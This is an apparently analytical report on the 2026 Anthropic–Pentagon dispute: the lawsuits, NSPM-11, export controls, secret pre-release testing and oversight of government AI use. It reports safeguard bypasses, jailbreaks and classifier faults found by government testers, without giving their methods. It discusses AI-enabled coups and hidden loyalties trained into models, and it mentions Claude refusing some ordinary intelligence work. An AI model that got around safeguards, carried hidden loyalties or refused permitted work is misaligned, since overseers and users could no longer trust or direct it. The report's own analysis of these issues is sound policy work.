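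On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in public on 26 February.

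At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

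Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said the two sides were "very close here".

### Why neither side gave way

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier that rules out some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic had banned. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’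 in Iran conflict*.

Officials also worried about reliability, since a commander cannot easily plan around a model that may refuse halfway through a mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the same argument for the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thought the courts should give more weight to the uncertainty a company creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

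Amodei presented the limits mainly as a judgement about what Claude could do. He said it was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

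Tests by Vals AI support Amodei's point about reliability. Vals AI showed models real satellite photographs of Minab, in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. When asked to identify military targets, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. The tests gave public models a simple request and did not evaluate a military targeting system, but this is the kind of mistake he had in mind.

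If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the two bans would have restricted little of its work at the time. The disagreement was mostly about future cases in which the law is unclear or the government's policy has changed. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the phone location records of millions of Americans and have a model search them for suspicious patterns. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably prohibit it.

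Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem because the Pentagon's main rules on them are in Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. In June the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. If a contract allows any lawful use, what it permits changes with such rules, but a specific ban stays until both sides agree to remove it.

### Two laws and two rulings

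The Pentagon had based the designation on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits. They have had opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate technology and so disrupt its use |
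| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its original argument. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. This danger is more plausible because testers could miss a well-hidden change. But Lin pointed out that it applies to other developers' models too, and that Anthropic differed only in its public disagreement with the Pentagon. She ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the Pentagon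 was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court read the law before it more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain uses, and that this counts as manipulating the technology even if the company has "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

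RedState explains that the rulings can coexist because only one of the two laws requires an adversary. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, because Lin concluded that officials were retaliating for criticism, while the appeals court majority found that they were responding to Anthropic's refusal of their contract terms.

The majority's reasoning could also affect other developers, since all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider. They warned that developers would be less willing to add safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic had asked for a rehearing a week earlier, arguing that the ruling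 gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, but the evidence is limited to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the government (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

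As of early December, the appeals court's ruling keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, and contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work. They can use it in other work, and other federal agencies can still buy it because of the California ruling.

Even the Pentagon's exclusion seems incomplete. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed. When a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He did not rule out other uses. In May he had called Mythos a separate national security matter. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was still experimenting with Mythos in August.

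Michael also told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState reports that the company had permitted it for the military. Anthropic's October rules against targeting software and armed drones may explain some of the difference, if they apply to government customers.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Yet OpenAI's published limits look very similar to those Anthropic wanted, with one additional ban. In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

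The difference may lie in the wording. A contract could allow all lawful uses and ban autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so the Pentagon would give up nothing by signing it. Amodei suspected something like this and told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". But he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its government business, so his opinion is weak evidence without the full contract.

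OpenAI also claimed less authority. In its July statement, it said companies should help inform decisions about military use but "not make them alone". This position may have been easier for Hegseth to accept than a public refusal.

Less is known about the terms that Google, xAI and the other companies accepted in May. Given Hegseth's January order, all of them probably agreed to some form of the clause that Anthropic rejected. They may have negotiated exceptions, but the Pentagon has not released the contracts.

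### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June, while both lawsuits were under way. It extended much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies.

The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to bring in models from several vendors. An agency with a second vendor ready has much less to fear if the first threatens to leave.

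NSPM-11 also says that no company should be able to disable a mission system, or alter one without approval. According to Lin's order, Claude already met most of this requirement on the Pentagon's systems because Anthropic could not access it there.

It is less clear whether a trained refusal counts as a way to "prevent use" of a system. If it does, agencies may have to demand models that never refuse a lawful request. Such models would be close to the helpful-only versions that testers use.

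The White House memorandum also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the clause is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute, and describes it as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. But the memorandum does not mention usage limits as such, and one of its policies forbids unlawful surveillance, so a company with narrow limits could argue that it was following the memorandum.

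Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. An exception could let an agency keep using a model from a company that the rest of the government was dropping. It is not publicly known whether the NSA needed one for Mythos.

### The export controls of June 2026

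On 12 June, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

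The government was concerned about a report from Amazon, whose researchers said they had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the workaround did not give ordinary users the more sensitive abilities reserved for Mythos 5. It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

The shutdown also cut off American users whom the order did not cover, including parts of the NSA, because the model's developer could not carry out the order selectively. NSPM-11 did not protect the NSA offices, because the order came from another part of the government, and the memorandum's rule against cutting off mission systems applies only to companies and adversaries.

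On 26 June the administration let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company agreed to make Fable 5's cyber abilities harder to misuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

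In the same year, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude, and a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards on the version sold to the public. Both policies widen the gap between what officials and ordinary customers can do with the same model.

### How much each side needs the other

The government could not have built Mythos 5, but it took the model away from nearly everyone with a single order. Anthropic had little choice but to comply. It could challenge an order in court, but the model would probably stay unavailable while the judges decided.

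The Pentagon's measures also threatened Anthropic's income. The company told Judge Lin that, if they took full effect, it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. Still, the dispute did not scare off investors, who valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A developer with that much private business can more easily afford to lose a government customer.

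Government agencies had come to depend on Anthropic too. Trump's order in February allowed six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that some agencies could not replace it immediately. Officials kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic while government lawyers were calling the company untrustworthy in court. Judge Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's ultimatum, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat.

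The Pentagon can replace Claude fairly easily for summarising documents or drafting reports, because several companies sell good models for this work. The choice is harder when one developer is clearly ahead at something the Pentagon badly wants, as Anthropic was at finding and exploiting software flaws in spring 2026. If a developer stopped supplying new versions, even an agency with its own copy of the weights could be using an older model than the public within a few months.

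## Who checks the government's tests and uses?

Once a model runs on a classified network, its developer can no longer watch what officials do with it. Courts, inspectors general, congressional committees and the executive branch's own lawyers are then left to check its use, mostly in secret. Outsiders know even less about the government's pre-release tests.

### What is secret

Executive Order 14409 made the test for covered frontier models classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that the order did not require the White House to publish the rest of the framework, and the White House chose not to. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), officials acknowledged in August that the framework itself was unclassified, but one said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

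Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the White House's AI pre-release review framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of those records, which is the best public guide to what exists.

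| Item | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|
| The framework | It is seven pages long and dated 31 July 2026 |
| The cyber test and its threshold | Nothing, because both are classified |
| Which models the NSA director has designated | Only what a company or official chooses to reveal |
| Test results | The same |
| Whether a company took part | The same; OpenAI confirmed it for Astra |
| The trusted partners | The government named them in 28 emails and letters to developers, all withheld |
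| The legal basis | The only record the government cites is a draft executive order from May, also withheld |

The refusal is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. The government withheld the framework partly under the act's first exemption, which covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it, which the rules allow in limited circumstances, or parts of it may have been classified all along. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

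The messages about trusted partners in the index begin on 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were already clearing particular customers before they had final written rules. The government says it chose the partners from confidential customer lists it had received, which suggests that the companies proposed most of the names.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including a 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out the executive order. The article, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar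 with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies.

Some officials saw the halt as a struggle over who would control the tests. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in evaluations, and other officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

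The Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, but within a week the page was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Reuters could not find out why, but the Journal's sources later said that White House officials had ordered the removal.

The halt outlasted the order's deadlines. CAISI had still not resumed publishing by 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, although Congress had begun asking about the halt in August. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent head, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's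 staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress its findings.

The British government now tells Americans more about how well American models can hack than their own government does. In December, UK AISI published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra against a simulated company network, including the success rate and a description of the target.

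### How much secrecy do the tests need?

If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on them and the scores would mean little. Attackers could also learn which methods worry officials most. Developers have secrets to protect too, and Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls the order's confidentiality rules critical for companies that want to stop information about their models from spreading.

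A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. He thinks nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to hide. He believes the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would keep private anyway. But if he is right, the public has even more reason to ask about the rules, because the order presents early access as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

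In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led 28 organisations in asking President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They pointed out that Congress was writing its own AI rules without having seen the administration's.

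They also worried that the secrecy would help the largest companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. The administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A small developer may therefore have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. If the framework requires expensive security, the developer will also have missed its chance to object.

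Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. When officials clear one company's model and delay another's, outsiders cannot tell whether test results or politics decided the outcome. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, notes that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company over its limits on how its models are used. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* proposes withholding only what could help an attacker, and publishing the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it.

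The case for keeping the test questions and unfixed flaws secret is strong, but it is much weaker for seven pages of procedure, parts of which people at the briefings have already described to reporters. Naming every trusted partner might reveal to foreign spies which organisations to target for a copy of the model, but that is no reason to hide how officials choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

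### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA helps write the cyber test, and its director decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists objects that when the agency both sets and applies the standard, nobody outside it can catch its mistakes. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to use the models it is judging in its own operations.

This could distort the NSA's decisions. Designating a model can give the government up to 30 days of early access, so the agency has a reason to set the threshold low. It may gain from keeping quiet about the flaws the model finds. It may also prefer that foreign governments and private defenders wait longer for a model that would help them fix the security holes the agency uses. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of this, but there probably wouldn't be even if it had, because the test, designations and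 results are all secret.

One reason people distrust the NSA is that it once put a backdoor in a random number generator that NIST had approved as a standard. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying branches.

The NSA argued that attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, which is also a good reason to involve it in testing AI. Few others in government can tell whether a model's attack would work on a well-defended network. The agency does sometimes put defence first. In December 2026 it urged operators of sensitive networks to move faster to new encryption, although a secret weakness in the old methods could have helped its codebreakers. But two companies had found that weakness, so the agency could hardly have expected to keep it secret for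 long.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the tests. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

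These centres would be independent of the developers but much less so of the government. The Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, pays for much of their work, and the Institute for Defense Analyses has done codebreaking research for the NSA for decades. An assessor from another department, or a security-cleared panel that reported to Congress, would be a stronger check on the NSA but would take longer to set up.

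### What happens to the flaws a model finds

When a US agency finds a software flaw that the maker does not know about, it can either tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

An agency that finds a flaw reports it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The other agencies have five business days to object. Disagreements they cannot settle go to a review board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could produce, and votes if it cannot reach consensus. If the board chooses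 disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. Every year, the government reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

The best-known failure predates the charter. For about five years, the NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England.

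Flaw-finding models could overwhelm this process. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which did not say how many the government kept secret. If an agency used a model under review to find 1,000 serious flaws in a month, the board would need about 167 hours to spend ten minutes on each, or roughly a month of full working days. Officials would probably have to decide on flaws in batches or let software sort them, and the sorting rules would then determine most outcomes.

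AI also weakens the case for keeping a software flaw secret, which depends on nobody else finding it. RAND's Ablon and Bogart estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders discover 5.7% of a secret stock of flaws each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the rate at 15–20%. At 5.7%, about 75% of the flaws are still secret after five years, and at 20%, about a third are. If AI raised the rate to 50%, only 3% would still be secret after five years.

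With early access, an agency may find a flaw a month before the trusted partners start searching the same code with the same model. Some of them will probably find it too, so the agency's secret would not last. Other flaws might stay undiscovered by others for much longer, because different models can find very different things, as Echo's comparison of three models suggested. The review board would have to guess which flaws other people's models will miss.

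Under an exception in the charter, a flaw can bypass the usual decision if an agreement with a partner restricts what the government may disclose. The executive order requires nondisclosure rules for models under review, and those rules could conceivably count as such an agreement. Applying them to flaws in other companies' software would make little sense, but one would have to read the framework to know whether they cover such flaws.

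The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs of software flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, notes that models like Mythos can help banks and hospitals patch flaws but can also help criminals exploit them. Protect Democracy believes GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to shield companies that share information. That law mostly limits the government to using shared information for protecting computer systems and against certain serious crimes. If it applies, the NSA should not be able to use the clearinghouse as a source of hacking tools. However, the government has not published the participation terms or named any participating company.

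### Checks on everyday use

US surveillance law mostly controls how agencies collect, keep and search information, rather than which software they use to analyse it. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, agencies generally need an order from a special court to target someone inside the United States. Section 702, added in 2008, lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, including messages they exchange with Americans. The court reviews the rules for searching those messages, but it usually hears only the government's side.

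Many of these rules date from a time when staff could read only a small share of what an agency collected. An analyst who reads 200 messages a working day would take about 20 years to read a million. A model could read them in hours and summarise what every American in the collection had been discussing. Looking up a named American is plainly a search under the rules, but it is less clear how the rules apply to a model that reads everything and then reports whatever looks interesting.

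Commercial data is an even larger gap. The NSA confirmed in a letter released in January 2024 that it buys some records of Americans' internet use without a warrant. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, has long urged Congress to ban such purchases when an agency would otherwise need a court order. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but that does little to restrain purchases the government considers lawful.

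Inspectors general can examine secret programmes and demand documents. But the defense secretary can cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from opening an investigation, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone. Also in January 2025, Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without enough members to act.

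The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The Pentagon must also report sensitive military cyber operations to the armed services committees within 48 hours. Lawmakers could learn from these reports that an operation took place without learning that a model had chosen the target or written the exploit. Committee staff would have to know to ask, and few have tested a frontier model without its safeguards.

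NSPM-11 relies heavily on the executive branch to police itself. For example, two presidential advisers receive reports of exceptions to its supplier rules. They may catch a careless exception, but they are unlikely to object to one the president wants.

Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the appointments frame model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy, pushing aside privacy and civil rights. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that if a government used a model's harmful abilities, "we wouldn't know".

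### If the staff cannot refuse

Oversight often depends on someone inside an agency objecting. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that an NSA surveillance programme was lawful. He and other senior officials prepared to resign, and President George W. Bush changed the programme.

Anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail when enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems trained to obey do that work, a few leaders may no longer need anyone else's consent. The AI could be openly loyal to a head of state, or someone could train a hidden loyalty into it. A small group could also have exclusive use of AI abilities such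 as hacking and strategic planning.

A helpful-only model is close to the obedient worker they describe, but a test copy that a few reviewers use for a month poses little danger of this kind. The danger would be much greater if an agency gave such a model to thousands of staff, connected it to weapons or surveillance systems, and then reduced the number of people involved.

Human restraint may be a weaker check than the argument assumes. The programme that Comey challenged had been running for more than two years with the cooperation of hundreds of people. Orders given to an AI also leave better records than spoken ones, so an inspector could find an illegal order in the logs, unless the leader who gave it controlled them. And in 2026 no official has sole use of the best models, and agencies still need many people to run the ones they have. These replies are fairly convincing about the near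 future, but less so about a time when AI can do most government work.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes training AI agents, especially those that exercise government power, to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. In principle this fits the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", since a model could refuse unlawful orders and still carry out every lawful one.

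The difficulty is who decides what is lawful. If the model must accept the view of the administration's lawyers, it will do little to check the administration. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may block legitimate missions, and Claude has already refused some ordinary intelligence work. Supporters could limit refusals to obvious crimes, much as soldiers must disobey plainly illegal orders. But an agency that holds the weights could train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. After the September appeals court ruling, a developer might also worry that the Pentagon would treat even a refusal to break the law as manipulation of its technology.

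A less intrusive option is for the model to keep working but report suspicious requests to someone outside the chain of command. Claude Gov's monitor already scores requests for risk, but the public doesn't know whether an inspector general can see the scores. If inspectors had access, a person would decide what to do about each warning, so no one would have to trust the model's legal judgement.

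### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reported that, as of early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they have standards to check against.

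Auditors could look at what the government's review may miss, such as how a company controls a strong model it never plans to release. Their independence will depend on the contracts, because an auditor that can lose its client has a reason to be lenient. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them altogether.

None of the announced deadlines applies to a government agency. An auditor might examine how Anthropic protects an unrestricted model before delivering it to the NSA, but would have no right to see what the NSA does with it.

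## Does government access help to control dangerous capabilities, or spread them?

When a government receives an unrestricted model, its experts may find dangers that the developer could not have found alone. But someone could also steal or misuse the model there, or it could do damage by accident. Which effect is larger depends on how the government gets the model, how many people use it and what they do with the results.

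### Testing with secret knowledge

A developer cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because the US government classifies most information about designing nuclear weapons. The developer's ordinary staff therefore cannot write the right questions or reliably recognise a dangerous answer.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, to test whether AI would share sensitive nuclear information. That October, President Biden called on the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

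NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed the company to see it, and the company turned it into a classifier. To protect its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts, and the NNSA confirmed which ones were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

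The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that almost three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts could still get through 80 of them without a mistake. That rate would produce many false alarms in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless.

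The classifier did make such mistakes when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

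The nuclear classifier is the clearest public example of a safeguard built with secret government knowledge. Governments also know things about biological weapons and hacking that companies do not, such as which steps held back past weapons programmes, but they have published much less about how they use that knowledge to test models.

### Repairs to the developers' safeguards

Government testers can be useful without secret information. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company patched a fault that had let some requests bypass the classifiers, and made the classifiers better at recognising disguised requests. The testers also found a jailbreak that worked on many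 kinds of request. Anthropic decided that blocking it would not be enough, so it redesigned the safeguards' underlying architecture.

The testers had access to far more than the public product. Anthropic gave them models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, including helpful-only versions that let them measure precisely how harmful an answer was. It also gave them internal documents, a record of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores, and spoke with them every day in critical periods. OpenAI gave similar help, including tools and details of safeguards that the public does not see, according to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

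Anthropic had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but little reason to invent faults in its own product. It did not say how many weaknesses the testers missed. Still, the repairs made the public models harder to misuse, so giving a few testers access to unprotected versions benefited people who would never use those versions. However, the documents and test results would be very useful to an attacker who stole them.

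### The Mythos test on classified systems

The most dramatic report of a benefit came at a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, when Senator Mark Warner said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The Economist printed the quotation three days later, and within about a week people on social media were claiming that Mythos had hacked the NSA.

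On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* prints in full. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together under Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software. Mythos found certain flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

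| Claim | Source | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, in an authorised test | An unnamed official | Fairly well, since Warner also described a test with quick results |
| Mythos broke into almost all classified systems within hours | Warner, repeating Rudd | Weakly: it is second-hand, and the official did not confirm any break-ins |
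| The test took place on 11 June and explains the next day's export controls | Tom's Hardware | Poorly: 11 June was the date of the hearing |
| Mythos hacked the NSA from outside | Social media posts | Not at all |

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. He inferred that the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* reports this as a fact about the test. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models when he made the remark, so he had a reason to choose a striking example.

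Even the modest version suggests that access has defensive value. An agency that finds a hole in its own network can close it before a foreign intelligence service gets in, and the agency would rarely let a company search that network unsupervised. But the official did not say how many flaws Mythos found, how serious they were, whether human testers had missed them, or whether anyone had fixed them.

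Fixing flaws quickly has become more important, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic tested how fast Mythos could use that information, using flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows that their makers had disclosed in January and February. Mythos produced its first demonstration of an attack on Windows in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). It could crash the system with 18 of the 21 Windows flaws, and it wrote eight separate exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. A department that takes a month to install updates may lose most of the benefit of finding the flaws early.

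### What EternalBlue suggests about theft

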